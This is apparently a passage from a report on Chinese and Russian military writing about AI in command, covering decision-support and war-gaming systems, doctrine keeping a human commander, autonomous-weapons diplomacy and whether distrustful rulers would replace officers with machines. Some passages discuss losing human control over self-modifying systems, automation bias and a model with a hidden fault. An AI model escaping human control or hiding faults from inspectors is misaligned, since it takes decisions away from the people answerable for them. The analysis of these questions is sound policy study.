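The software simulates each remaining plan a thousand times. Plan A takes the harbour in 82% of runs with an average of 30 casualties, and plan B in 71% with an average of 15. The commander has to decide whether an extra 11 percentage points are worth 15 more casualties. At that rate, a certain capture would be worth about 136 casualties (15 divided by 0.11), so he should choose plan A if he values the harbour more highly than that. The software helps his judgement by making the trade-off explicit, though its numbers are only as good as its model of the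 enemy.

During execution, the system sends orders to units and drones while the commander approves strikes or watches them. When one company gets stuck, the software starts suggesting new routes and targets every two minutes. An hour later he has approved 30 changes. Each one looked sensible, but together they may amount to a plan he would have rejected at the start. He has lost track of the plan again, as he did among the discarded plans, but this time it does more harm because his troops are already moving and he has no time to compare alternatives.

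He could protect himself by setting limits beforehand, such as requiring the software to stop and ask if expected casualties exceed 40. Sheng, Liang and Song recommend similar safeguards. They want a traceable record of how the system generates each plan, and human review points in the decision chain. They also want the system to switch automatically to human judgement when its confidence is low, though an overconfident system would never trigger the switch.

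### What Chinese developers have built

The closest thing to a machine commander that Chinese researchers have described works only in a laboratory. In *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, Chen reported in 2024 that a team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing had built a "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. The team gave it supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. It could not hold that role outside the laboratory because only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA.

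Jia's team modelled the system on human commanders, including their experience, personality and flaws. Officers could play against it in exercises at any hour without taking up a general's time. But it is poor evidence that machines will outperform commanders, because although it might be faster and never tire, its ideas come from the people it imitates.

AlphaWar, from China's Institute of Automation, is a better test because it learns partly by playing against itself. *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* (Chen) reports that experienced players failed to identify it as a machine, so its developers claimed it had passed the Turing test. It still trailed the best human strategists in coordinating units and using weapons, which are a large part of a commander's job. Another war-gaming system, War Skull, reached its second generation in 2020, according to Defense One (2025), but it is uncertain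 how well its results carry over to real combat.

Other systems are decision aids. A laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University developed "Aiwu LLM+", which combines a language model with data analysis and a virtual assistant to help plan tasks. The "digital chief of staff" that beat or helped officers in simulated landings is more advanced. CW Pakistan reports that Bo Huang and colleagues, who described it in a March 2026 paper, had embedded it in a command platform that can support a battalion. According to The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, the system was over 90% accurate at identifying relevant information. This measures prediction, and a system could do well on it and still recommend a bad plan.

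### Why war is harder than Go

Writers who expect machines to surpass commanders often cite the board game Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned from human games and beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and then beat AlphaGo. Some writers in Takagi's survey conclude that AI could likewise learn to fight future wars without studying past ones, and that eventually only another AI could defeat it.

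If these theorists are right, the official argument that machines lack originality fails. AlphaZero played moves that surprised experts because it had not learned from them. A system trained without PLA manuals might also find an attack that no staff officer would consider.

But self-play worked in Go because of features that war lacks. Go has fixed rules, while armies change their weapons and tactics during a war and sometimes break its laws. Go players see the whole board, while commanders see only part of the battlefield, and the enemy falsifies some of that. AlphaZero could play millions of games and learn from each result, whereas China last fought a large war in 1979. Go also has a clear winner, so nobody had to tell AlphaZero how many stones a corner was worth, but in war someone has to decide whether the harbour is worth 136 casualties.

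Programs have beaten professional poker players without seeing their cards, so hidden information alone would not keep humans in command. But poker has exact rules, so a computer can simulate it perfectly. A war simulator depends on its designers' estimates of radar range, supply and morale, and a machine that trains in it learns those estimates. If the simulator wrongly lets drones recover from jamming after a minute, for example, the machine will learn to fly them straight through jamming, which will win simulated battles but lose the drones in a real one.

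*WARBENCH* (2026), a test of language models on 136 military scenarios, provides some evidence on how machines handle hidden and false information. As the researchers removed information, the quality of the models' decisions collapsed after a certain point instead of declining gradually. Contradictory information did more damage than missing information. One model scored 0.74 out of 1 with 40% of the information missing, and considerably less when the same share was contradictory. These results may not apply to systems that learn by self-play, as AlphaZero did, and newer language models may do better. Human officers also make worse decisions when information is missing or false, so a fair comparison would give them the same scenarios.

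Theorists could reply that a machine only has to be better than the officer it replaces, and few PLA officers have fought a war either. That is a good point, and it may be enough for some tasks. In air defence or a duel between drones, the rules are mostly physical, each side soon learns the result, and engineers can test the simulator against real flights, so self-play could well produce better tactics. It is much less likely to produce a machine that can command a formation in a long campaign, where there are few real cases and the aim may change.

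### How both views appear in print

The optimists and the defenders of the commander can publish side by side partly because they write about different times. The official rule governs today's commanders, while Hu and Sun place independent AI command in an undated future. The kinds of text also differ, since a book or signed theory article may speculate about AGI, but officers need regulations they can follow now. Some of the speculation comes from within the military establishment. In January 2025 PLA Daily published an article on AGI and war by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, available in English as *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. Both work at the same college as Jia's team, and Hu Xiaofeng, who has held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large-scale computer war-gaming system.

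Sheng, Liang and Song write that people will move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and may finally be "outside the loop", but in the same article they insist on final human control. They reconcile the two by having humans design the rules and act as last arbiter. Commanders would set rules of engagement and limits of authority in advance, and many small "micro decision centres" would then act on their own. This is still human judgement if the rules are specific, but a rule as broad as "destroy the enemy's air defences" would leave the machine to make almost every important decision.

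They also want the combat system to keep learning during a war, like a living organism. This is hard to reconcile with China's 2022 working paper for the United Nations, which lists the ability to learn during use beyond human expectations among the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. A Chinese diplomat could answer that a network is not a weapon, or that its learning stays within expectations. But as software links more weapons, it becomes harder to distinguish a weapon from the network.

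In 2026 senior officers and the leadership pressed for faster adoption of AI. Liu (2026) reports that a PLA Daily commentary in April called the use of AI in the US-Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point" and urged the PLA to integrate AI faster. Internetua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that in July Xi called for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI and raised the subject at a Politburo study session. His call gives officers good reason to propose more autonomous systems but does not change who decides.

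The journal China Military Science then published two articles on the subject, which Internetua also describes. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote that algorithms should produce optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. In the same issue, scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed using algorithms to help commanders process information and develop their own plans. Zhu's wording is bolder, but Internetua quotes it in translation, and "automate decisions" could mean anything from choosing a radio frequency to ordering a strike.

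These differences may become harder to leave unresolved as the technology improves. In 2021 Hu and Sun expected AI to do mainly routine tasks until about 2030, but by March 2026 Bo Huang's team had a system that could identify what information a battalion commander still needed. If AI continues to advance faster than Hu and Sun expected, the officers who write the PLA's regulations will have to settle well before the 2050s how much a swarm may decide.

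## The Russian position: automated command under a responsible commander

Russian military writers also want the commander to make the final decision. Chinese writers mostly argue for this from responsibility and from the Marxist teaching that people decide wars, while Russian writers start from Soviet military science, which treated command as a process that staffs could calculate and machines could partly automate. The Russians keep a commander at the end of the process because their country's system of single command makes one person answerable for a unit, and because most of them doubt that software can cope with battle.

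### Command as a calculation

The Russian word for command, *upravlenie*, also means controlling a machine or managing a factory. From the late 1950s, Soviet theorists borrowed ideas from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. They described an army as a system in which headquarters collects reports, compares them with the plan and sends out corrections. They also taught that war follows objective laws, so commanders were supposed to support their decisions with calculations.

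The most important calculation was the correlation of forces, a comparison of the two sides' fighting strength. Because weapons differ in quality, staffs gave each type a coefficient for its value relative to a standard weapon. They multiplied each coefficient by the number of weapons of that type, added the results for each side, and compared the ratio of the two totals with the norm for the planned operation. The following figures are invented.

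| Weapon | Coefficient | Attacker | Attacker's points | Defender | Defender's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1.5 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Guns | 1.0 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | | | 120 | | 60 |

The attacker has a superiority of 2 to 1. If the norm for a breakthrough is 3 to 1, he needs another 60 points, which he could get by moving in 40 more tanks. A computer can do this calculation instantly, and the result is useful to a staff deciding where to concentrate its forces.

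Russian authors have started to include AI in this calculation. According to Puranen and Kukkola, they see it as a disproportionate factor that could offset an enemy's strength at fairly low cost. Some claim that AI could make weapons five to fifteen times more effective. Puranen and Kukkola trace this claim to a 2021 article by Colonel General Zarudnitskiy, who headed the General Staff Academy, and a 2023 article on strike aircraft by Ermolin, Zubov and Fomin, but report no test or formula that supports it.

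The result depends heavily on this figure. If AI makes the attacker's guns five times as effective, they are worth 150 points instead of 30, and the attacker's superiority rises to 4 to 1. If it makes them fifteen times as effective, the ratio is 9 to 1. But if both sides' guns become five times as effective, the ratio is about 1.7 to 1. This is worse for the attacker than before either side had AI, because guns make up a larger share of the defender's force.

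A coefficient is also an average. Suppose enemy jamming disables the attacker's AI every other day, so that his guns are on average three times as effective. The calculation then gives exactly 3 to 1, and the staff may conclude that the attack meets the norm. But on the day of the attack, the real ratio will be either 4 to 1 or 2 to 1.

Soviet staffs could adjust their calculations for terrain or prepared defences, but surprise, morale and a unit's trust in its officers are much harder to quantify. No coefficient can determine whether the ground is worth the casualties. Soviet doctrine left that judgement to the commander or, more often, to his superiors.

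### From fixed rules to forecasts

The Soviet Union began building automated command systems, known by the Russian initials ASU, in the 1950s. Luzin writes in *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army* that they began in the missile programme and that versions for the air force, navy and ground forces followed between the 1960s and the 1980s. But the army had few of them and lacked the communications and reconnaissance equipment to supply them with data. For two decades after the Soviet collapse, Russian forces fought without relying on them.

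Most of these systems follow rules that engineers write in advance. An air defence system, for example, might assign any aircraft approaching faster than a set speed to the nearest battery with missiles left. Puranen and Kukkola note that even the most advanced ones use static algorithms and do not learn. This makes them rigid, but an officer can find out why the system chose a particular battery, and repeating a test gives the same result. A learning system may perform better but offers neither advantage.

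Since the early 2000s the Defence Ministry has tried to join such systems into one digital network of sensors, headquarters and weapons. According to *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the network is meant to continuously update the picture of the battle, pass on orders and targets, and record events as they happen. Its purpose is to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. The ministry has issued many technical standards and in 2013 adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, for its command systems, but it has not produced a complete network that works down to the front line. CSIS blames organisation more than technology. For example, developers often receive data late, and the ministry still relies heavily on paper questionnaires to find out what users need.

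Russian planners want to add an "intelligent component", an AI that would forecast the depth and speed of an advance, the likely losses and other overall results. It would then put these forecasts on a map and develop alternative courses of action for both sides. The commander would choose among them and remain responsible for the decision.

Soviet staffs tried to obtain similar forecasts from norms and coefficients, so AI would fit into the existing planning process. A system trained on reports that understate losses will forecast losses that are too low, just as a staff would with a bad coefficient. A staff officer can look up the coefficient and dispute it, but he may not know which training data led to the system's forecast.

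The planned component also depends on technology that Russia has developed unevenly. CSIS reports Russian assessments on the standard technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for basic research to 9 for proven use. Systems that recognise images, radar returns and sounds score between 6 and 9. Systems that process language, which the component needs to read orders and reports, score only 1 to 3. The language score may soon be out of date, because CSIS also finds that Russian developers are adapting foreign models that anyone can download, such as Mistral and Qwen.

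### Burenok's argument against automating command

Vasily Burenok, a retired major general who led the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, gave one of the clearest Russian explanations of this difference in an April 2021 article in Voennaya Mysl, the Defence Ministry's theoretical journal. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) reviews the article and quotes it at length.

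Burenok complains that Russian writers use "AI" for almost any device with a simple program. He reserves the term for a computer that can make decisions under serious uncertainty, with incomplete information, and improve its own software to deal with situations nobody programmed it for. Ordinary automation handles cases its designers foresaw, so by this definition the older command systems contain no AI.

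Burenok considers weapons easier to automate than command because weapons have narrower tasks. An anti-ship missile has to distinguish a ship from the sea, and engineers can describe both in advance. A headquarters has no such fixed task. He argues that combat situations do not repeat, so nobody can write algorithms for every case. He says this is why automation has so far only prepared information for the commander's decision.

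This argument is strong against fixed rules but weak against AI as Burenok defines it, since such a system could handle a new situation. The words "so far" also leave the question open. If a machine could command brilliantly, Burenok's argument would lose most of its force, but the Chinese argument from responsibility would still hold.

He did expect such a machine to take a long time. The unsolved problems he lists include formally describing how people reason in combat and building a system that understands informal commands from someone in mortal danger. He also expected military AI to remain specialised because a general system would cost too much to build and work less efficiently. That prediction has not held up well, since general language models now exist and Russian developers can adapt them without paying to build them.

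Burenok also warns that humanity is taking "a very risky path" if designers let even a perfect system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms. Here he worries that people might lose control of a capable system, whereas elsewhere he doubts that the system would be capable enough.

*Russian military debates AI development and use* (Bendett, 2023) describes other Russian researchers who think machines will always lack something a commander has. They argue that a neural network learns from experts, official documents and manuals, so it will miss the risky and inventive solutions that people find under stress. They add that a person's lifetime of experience cannot, even in principle, fit into any program. The first point, like the Chinese argument about originality, is weaker against a system that learns by playing against itself. The second may be true, but a machine that thinks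 differently from a commander could still make better decisions.

### Forecasts of faster and more autonomous war

In a 2022 article on future wars in *Voennaya Mysl* (no. 6), Lieutenant General Sergeantov and two co-authors gave a reason for relying more on AI. They write that weapons have become so effective, and battles so fast, that a commander's mistakes do more harm and he may lack the time or resources to correct them. They expect AI-based systems to keep decisions both fast and accurate, and call this "the reality of tomorrow". The American research organisation CNA translated the article in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022).

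Sergeantov and his co-authors do not say who would make the final decision. They foresee many small battles between "fully or partially autonomous groups", by which they mean groups of troops fighting separately. Such groups would need commanders who can act on their own, but a network that lets headquarters see everything may discourage them from doing so.

They also weaken the case for a single command network. They observe that a more complex command system has more vulnerable parts, and recommend paralysing the enemy's command at the start of a war. An enemy could do the same to Russia. An army that relied on AI forecasts would then have to fight without them, under officers who were perhaps used to having them.

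Their forecasting record is a reason for some caution. After Russia had invaded Ukraine, they repeated the view that a large-scale war was unlikely before 2030. They also expected continuous front lines to disappear, but the two armies in Ukraine soon faced each other along a front of roughly 1,000 kilometres.

Other Russian authors expect robots to choose targets themselves. In the literature that Puranen and Kukkola review, future robots differ from older ones because they can select a target, attack it independently and operate in a swarm. The most advanced would be fully autonomous and make decisions through algorithms and pattern recognition. These authors expect such robots to reduce casualties and replace expensive equipment and specialists. Most think development will take 10 to 15 years, reject the idea of humanoid "terminators", and recognise ethical risks.

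At a military forum in 2022, Vasily Yelistratov, the head of the ministry's AI directorate, said that "a war of the future is a war of machines" (TASS, 2022). He added that this was a matter for the future and that the ministry still paid great attention to training people. *Artificial intelligence to be used in army decision-making* (TASS, 2022) reported that in December of that year Putin called for more AI at all levels of military decision-making and said that weapons working quickly and almost automatically had proved the most efficient. Russian officers could take the speech as encouragement to automate, even though Putin did not tell them to give up the final decision.

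Russia may already have a system that does more than advise. The British think tank Chatham House, citing Russian news reports, describes an electronic warfare system called Bylina that reportedly identifies enemy radios and radars, decides which to jam and with what equipment, and sends orders to battalion and company command posts. Jamming rarely kills anyone directly, so the ministry may accept more autonomy there. But if the reports are accurate, soldiers are carrying out a machine's orders, which is hard to describe as decision support. Press reports about new Russian weapons are often exaggerated, and it is unclear from these whether an officer can stop an order before it goes out.

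### What the Defence Ministry and diplomats promise

The Russian Defence Ministry's main statement on military AI is the concept it adopted in 2022, which covers how the armed forces develop and use AI weapons. Russia's 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General names the concept but does not describe its contents. *No New Rules Needed* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, says that the concept contains internal guidelines on human accountability.

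Bendett mentions a public ministry document from March 2023 that requires human control over many aspects of military AI. Its subject and date suggest it is a version of the same concept. Neither account mentions a minimum time for a human decision or an officer's right to overrule a recommendation. The concept's title refers to weapons systems, so the text may barely cover software that recommends a plan to a headquarters.

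Russia has told the UN that responsibility for an AI weapon rests with the official who gives it a mission and orders its use. This official should understand how the system works and decide whether using it is feasible. But Russia says each state may choose its own forms of human control, which may include "means other than direct control". The forms it lists include limits on the types of targets, the area, the duration and the scale of use, as well as testing, operator training and even factory quality checks.

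Suppose an officer sends a drone to destroy radars in a certain area for two hours and then goes off duty. The drone picks its targets without anyone's approval. As long as it is reliable and someone can deactivate it, Russia could say that a human controlled it, since an official chose the target type, area and time. But nobody is required to be watching if a field hospital switches on a generator and the drone mistakes it for a radar.

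Russia also says the control system should allow intervention by a human operator "or the upper-level control system", which could be another machine. Elsewhere in the submission, Russia suggests continuous monitoring by an operator who can end the mission, but only as one of several ways states could reduce risk.

Russian diplomats reject any international standard that would settle these details. They call "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement" political terms with no legal basis. A working paper by the Russian Federation (2021) opposes both a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and a moratorium on their development. The Russian Foreign Ministry also objects to "artificial prohibitions" and deadlines and says the existing law of war is sufficient. In a 2024 submission, the Russian Federation insisted on keeping the talks in the Geneva expert group,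 which decides by consensus, so that Russia can block any result it dislikes.

China supports a treaty in principle but describes the forbidden weapons so narrowly that almost none would qualify, whereas Russia refuses to divide weapons into good and bad ones. The practical result may be similar, because both keep the freedom to build weapons that select their own targets. Russia also argues that automated weapons can reduce civilian deaths because they do not get tired or frightened. The Lieber Institute replies that Russian drone operators with full control over their weapons have deliberately attacked civilians, which better sensors would not prevent.

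### How Russian and Chinese authors differ

Puranen and Kukkola's comparison, published in December 2025, is the most useful guide to how Russian and Chinese theory differ. They collected Russian articles from a commercial database of military periodicals and Chinese material from academic databases, books, magazines and newspapers. They marked the passages on AI, grouped them by theme and reduced the themes to seven core assumptions in the Russian texts and six in the Chinese ones.

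| Subject | Russian authors | Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|
| AI in command | Supports the commander | Forms a "hybrid intelligence" with the commander |
| Military power | A coefficient, or an improvement in existing weapons | A new form of war |
| Organisation | Hardly discussed | Flexible groups of people and machines replace traditional units |
| Main concern | Deterrence, sovereignty and the threat from AI | The chance to overtake the United States |

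The Russian and Chinese armies' different views of AI in command fit the history of each army's ideas. Russian staff officers have long planned with calculators and tables, and can see AI as a similar aid. Chinese writers work from an official sequence of forms of war that leads to intelligentised war, so they have reason to ask how AI will change command as a whole. Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China's position as a rising power may also explain the more hopeful tone of Chinese writing.

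They interpreted the texts and did not count how many authors supported or opposed each idea, so their finding that Russians seldom endorse merging people and machines is an impression of the literature. The contrast between the Chinese and Russian writing may also come partly from the type of publication. The Chinese material includes whole books on future war, which leave room to speculate about the distant future, while much of the Russian material comes from journals that deal with planning and equipment. The general finding about Russia still seems sound, because Chatham House reached a similar one in 2021 from different material, describing the Russian approach as evolutionary, with AI strengthening established methods of warfare.

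Bendett, however, reports that some Russian experts believe their military intends to move fully from human to machine decision-making. Others say that setting goals is a human task today but that people may hand over more functions to machines as AI improves. These views resemble those of the Chinese theorists who expect machine command, though Russian authors have no official timetable of stages to link them to.

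### Less time to use the final say

Sergeantov and his co-authors expect commanders to have less time to correct mistakes. This makes it more important for a commander to check a plan before he approves it, but he also has less time to do so. Russian doctrine gives him the final decision without guaranteeing him time to check the plan.

Software could in theory give a Russian commander more time to think and coordinate. CSIS reports that Russian commanders spend over 55% of their planning and execution time drafting, presenting and approving documents. For example, a commander with ten hours to prepare an attack might spend 5.5 of them on paperwork and have 4.5 left for thinking and coordination. If AI halved the paperwork to 2.75 hours, he would have 7.25 left. But if his superior noticed that staffs were working faster and shortened the deadline to six hours, he would have only 3.25 left,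 less than before. The saved time may well be used to attack sooner, because the main purpose of the automated network is to shorten delays.

Luzin warns that officers might follow the system's recommendations mechanically to avoid responsibility, a danger that Russian theorists recognise. Or they might ignore the system because its designers do not understand battle. He also warns that developers will try to turn initiative and thinking under uncertainty into algorithms. He links this risk to a late Soviet belief, which the political elite and the developers still share, that social processes are fully manageable.

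A connected command system also makes it easier for senior officers to take over decisions from their subordinates. Luzin gives the example of autumn 2020, when the national defence centre in Moscow directly managed the movement of Russian peacekeepers from their base in the Volga region to an airfield, on their way to Nagorno-Karabakh. He expects that in a unified system junior officers will keep passing information and responsibility upwards until they overload the centre. A general in Moscow who has to settle hundreds of questions a day has even less time for each one than a battalion commander, and is further from the evidence.

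## The claim that rulers who distrust officers will prefer machines

A leader who moves decisions to the capital because he doubts his subordinates still needs people to carry them out. Some scholars and military analysts expect him to try to avoid relying on those people too. Their substitution claim is that rulers who distrust their officers will replace officers' judgement with machines. If they are right, such rulers have a motive to break the official promise that the commander decides, even if their armies keep repeating it.

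### Who makes the claim

Michael Horowitz's *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, named ISIS, democracies and autocracies as possible customers in its subtitle. Horowitz thought the debate about armed robots focused on American drones and could miss important trends elsewhere. Autocracies belong on the list because a ruler who fears his own soldiers gains from needing fewer of them. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) suggested that a threat to automate nuclear launch might be more believable from autocratic regimes known to distrust their military.

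The researcher Heather Roff set out the reasoning in March 2016 on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, though she was writing about repression at home, not war. She argued that rulers stay in power by giving money and status to the people they depend on, including those who do the violence. Those people can become dissatisfied, ask for more or change sides, while an autonomous weapon needs neither pay nor status. A ruler with enough of these weapons could intimidate his supporters and would no longer have to reward them. Roff answered the objection that every regime has needed human enforcers by saying that no regime has yet had an alternative.

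In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A military court later jailed him, but his army went in under other officers. His refusal shows why a ruler might want weapons that cannot refuse orders, though the case also shows that replacing the officer may be enough.

The US Army's Training and Doctrine Command applied the claim to China in a report on large-scale combat up to 2034. Inside Telecom's *Chinese Intelligentized Warfare Grows Stronger* quotes the command's judgement that China's leaders worry about corruption in the PLA and want to "remove the individual soldier from the decision-making process" as far as possible, in favour of guidance from machines. This is an American assessment, and PLA Daily has published the opposite view for years. Soldiers who receive guidance from machines can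 also still ignore it.

In *China's AI Arsenal*, an article in the American journal Foreign Affairs, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) are more concerned with skill. They write that China's political and military leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and fear that it could not keep up in a fast-changing war. They think the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support systems as alternatives to a weak and inexperienced officer corps. They describe this as a risk and do not claim that China has adopted it as policy.

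Whether machines would help a ruler who distrusts his officers depends on why he distrusts them. If he doubts their skill, giving them software that advises them may be enough. If he doubts their loyalty, advice is of little use because a disloyal officer can ignore it, so the ruler would have to give the officer's power to a machine. If he doubts their honesty, machines may not help much, because officers also buy the machines. Li Shangfu, China's defence minister until October 2023, had earlier run the department that buys the PLA's weapons, and the Party expelled him in 2024 for bribery among other offences.

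### A ruler's choice in numbers

In an example with invented figures, a ruler must choose either an experienced officer or a machine to command a campaign. The officer would win 70% of the time and the machine 60%. Victory is worth 100 points to the ruler, and betrayal by the commander is worth minus 1,000, because the ruler could lose his office and his life. He scores each choice as the chance of winning times 100, minus the risk of betrayal times 1,000.

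| Who commands | Chance of winning | Risk of betrayal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer the ruler distrusts | 70% | 2% | 50 |
| An officer the ruler trusts | 70% | 0.1% | 69 |
| A machine that nobody can turn against him | 60% | 0% | 60 |
| A machine whose controller is as risky as the distrusted officer | 60% | 2% | 40 |
| The distrusted officer, with software to advise and watch him | 75% | 1% | 65 |

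The officer's better chance of winning is worth 10 points to the ruler, and a 1% risk of betrayal cancels that advantage. He therefore prefers the officer when the risk is below 1%, for example 0.1%, and the machine when it is above 1%. This threshold is very low. A ruler who sees a 2% chance that a general will move against him would be right, by his own values, to choose the machine and accept more defeats.

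The result assumes that nobody controls the machine. In practice somebody writes its software, holds its passwords and can change its orders. If that person is as likely to betray the ruler as the officer was, the machine's score falls to 40 and the distrusted officer is the better choice again, because the ruler has given up ten points of fighting ability without reducing the risk of betrayal.

A reader of Roff's post suggested a way to reduce this risk. Remote operators could be fewer than the soldiers they replace, digital records would show what they did, and a few armed loyalists could guard them in a small number of buildings. If the 2% comes from 50 officers who each carry a 0.04% risk, five operators with the same individual risk would bring the total down to 0.2%, and the machine would score 58. But five people who control every weapon could do far more damage than one general with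 one army. If most generals' plots fail, 1,000 is an average loss, and a plot by the operators might mean a loss of 10,000. A 0.2% risk of losing 10,000 would take off 20 points and bring the machine's score back to 40.

The ruler can also keep the officer, give him software that improves his decisions, and use other software to watch him (last row of the table). If this raises the chance of winning to 75% and halves the risk of betrayal, the score is 65, which is better than even the perfectly obedient machine's. For a ruler with this option, distrust is a reason to buy more software while keeping human command.

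Fear of defeat changes the result too. The example so far gives a lost war a value of zero, but defeat often brings a ruler down. If defeat is instead valued at −200 points, the distrusted officer scores −10 and the obedient machine −20, so the ruler should choose the officer despite the 2% risk. Some rulers have behaved this way. Saddam Hussein tightly controlled his generals early in Iraq's war with Iran, but he gave them more freedom after Iranian forces captured the Faw peninsula in 1986.

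Better machines would strengthen the substitution claim. If a machine won as often as the officer, the ruler could choose between them on loyalty alone, without giving up victories for safety. Almost the only remaining question would be who controls the machine.

### What the PLA has asked companies to build

For *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified the requests with keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset themselves. The requests mainly invite bids from companies that have not traditionally worked for the military.

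The PLA wanted software that would monitor news and social media, predict how political events would unfold, and help commanders plan responses. It asked for a system that could automatically combine intelligence from several sources about one target, and another that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. No staff could steer 80 aircraft by hand, so the second system would need considerable autonomy. But most of the headquarters software would provide information to people who would still make the decisions.

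Probasco and colleagues write that such systems matter especially to the PLA because it sees them as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. They cite an earlier article by Bresnick, not the procurement requests, for the statement that the PLA lacks trust in its officers' decisions. The requests show what the PLA wanted, but buyers seldom mention distrust of their own staff in a tender.

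Other armies also want decision-support software. Probasco and her co-authors mention the American Maven system, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta. If states that trust their officers also buy such software, buying it is weak evidence of distrust. A request for a system that stops officers from overruling its recommendations, or that sends orders directly to their subordinates, would be much stronger evidence.

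The documents also leave out classified projects. Many describe small experiments with deadlines of three to six months, and the researchers could not establish whether the PLA adopted the results. The collection therefore does not distinguish inexpensive trials that failed from trials that changed how brigades work.

Some requests fit the distrust explanation better, but they concern surveillance. The PLA asked for software to monitor mobile phones and give people risk scores based on the dangerous websites where they had registered. These included gambling and loan platforms, which can expose a person to blackmail. Probasco and her co-authors could not tell whether the people to be monitored were PLA personnel. If they were, the PLA wanted machines to supervise its officers, as in the last row of the table, and did not need to replace them.

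### The purges and the empty Commission

Xi's distrust of his senior officers is much easier to document than his plans for software. The Party appointed six men to serve under him on the Central Military Commission in October 2022, and only one still had his seat when Lim wrote in August 2026.

| Member appointed in 2022 | Main post | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Lost his posts in October 2023 |
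| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspended in November 2024, later expelled from the Party |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Expelled from the Party in October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Vice-chairman | Under investigation from January 2026 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Under investigation from January 2026 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of discipline inspection | Remains, and became vice-chairman in October 2025 |

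The defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli on 24 January 2026. Lim describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Their removal left only Xi, whom Lim calls a military amateur, and Zhang Shengmin, who built his career investigating officers and has never commanded troops in the field. It also left the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, without a chief for the first time since the Cultural Revolution.

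The Party's Central Committee usually settles appointments to the Commission at its plenums, the full meetings it holds about once a year. New members could quickly fill the empty seats, but they could not easily replace the combat experience the Commission has lost. Zhang Youxia fought against Vietnam, and few officers of his generation are still serving.

Lim argues that the purges contradict the PLA's own doctrine, which treats experienced commanders as irreplaceable even as the army runs out of them. He traces both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI to Xi's problem of keeping control of an army whose competence he does not fully trust. On this account, Xi distrusts his human commanders and hopes that machines will compensate. In Lim's view, Xi appears willing to tolerate a hollow Commission.

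The contradiction is real but mainly practical. The doctrine requires a human commander who can answer for his decisions, and a newly promoted general with no experience of war meets that requirement. He will probably depend more on his staff and its software than Zhang Youxia would have. The PLA could therefore follow the letter of its doctrine while machines gained influence, without anyone deciding to replace officers.

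The chronology fits Lim's account only in part. Xi called for faster intelligentisation in 2017, about six years before the removals began, and the PLA published its requests for AI before most of these men lost their posts. The purges therefore cannot have started the drive for military AI, though they could have increased the PLA's need for it. Xi may also have doubted his officers long before he removed them.

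Xi's choice of whom to keep also counts against a simple version of the substitution claim. He investigated officers he distrusted and kept the man who runs the investigations. The officers who could threaten him were at the top, while the command software that Chinese developers have described helps battalion headquarters or plays war games in a laboratory. A battalion commander is rarely in a position to overthrow anyone, so replacing him with software would do little for Xi's safety, even if it improved the battalion's tactics. Doubts about officers' competence explain software at that level better than fear of a coup does.

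### Why the Party may distrust the machine too

PLA Daily openly rejects replacing human commanders with machines, and Xi could stop it from doing so if that conflicted with his policy. An announced policy of replacement is therefore very unlikely. The newspaper's position is weaker evidence against a quiet policy, since a leader who meant to reduce his officers' role would have good reason to keep reassuring them.

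The Party has its own reasons to be cautious about AI. Since August 2023 Chinese rules have required generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. These rules don't govern military software, but they show that the Party thinks it has to supervise what models produce. It has decades of practice in supervising officers through commissars, Party committees and promotions, but it can't promote a model for loyalty, and inspectors may find it hard to tell whether a model has a hidden fault.

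Buying AI also brings new people into the chain of command. The PLA is turning to commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry, whose engineers have not lived under military discipline. Probasco and her colleagues found that the PLA also sought advanced chips from the American companies NVIDIA and AMD, and models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which were trained on American hardware. In the example above, each supplier adds to the 2% risk attached to whoever controls the machine.

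An enemy can influence a machine without working for its supplier. Bresnick and colleagues point out that some of the decision software the PLA requested would use open sources, so an opponent could flood social media with false signals or disrupt commercial satellite images. They fear that the PLA could misread military and diplomatic signals if it relies too much on such systems. A ruler who worries that his generals will deceive him would also have to consider whether the United States could deceive his software more easily.

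Rulers may also not want to hand control to machines because, as Schwartz and Horowitz observe, political leaders are often reluctant to give up personal control over crucial decisions. An officer at least waits for orders and can explain himself afterwards, whereas a machine that decides faster than the ruler can follow takes the decision away from both of them. This reluctance should be greatest for the decisions that matter most to the ruler's survival, so he is more likely to replace officers with machines in drone defence than in high command.

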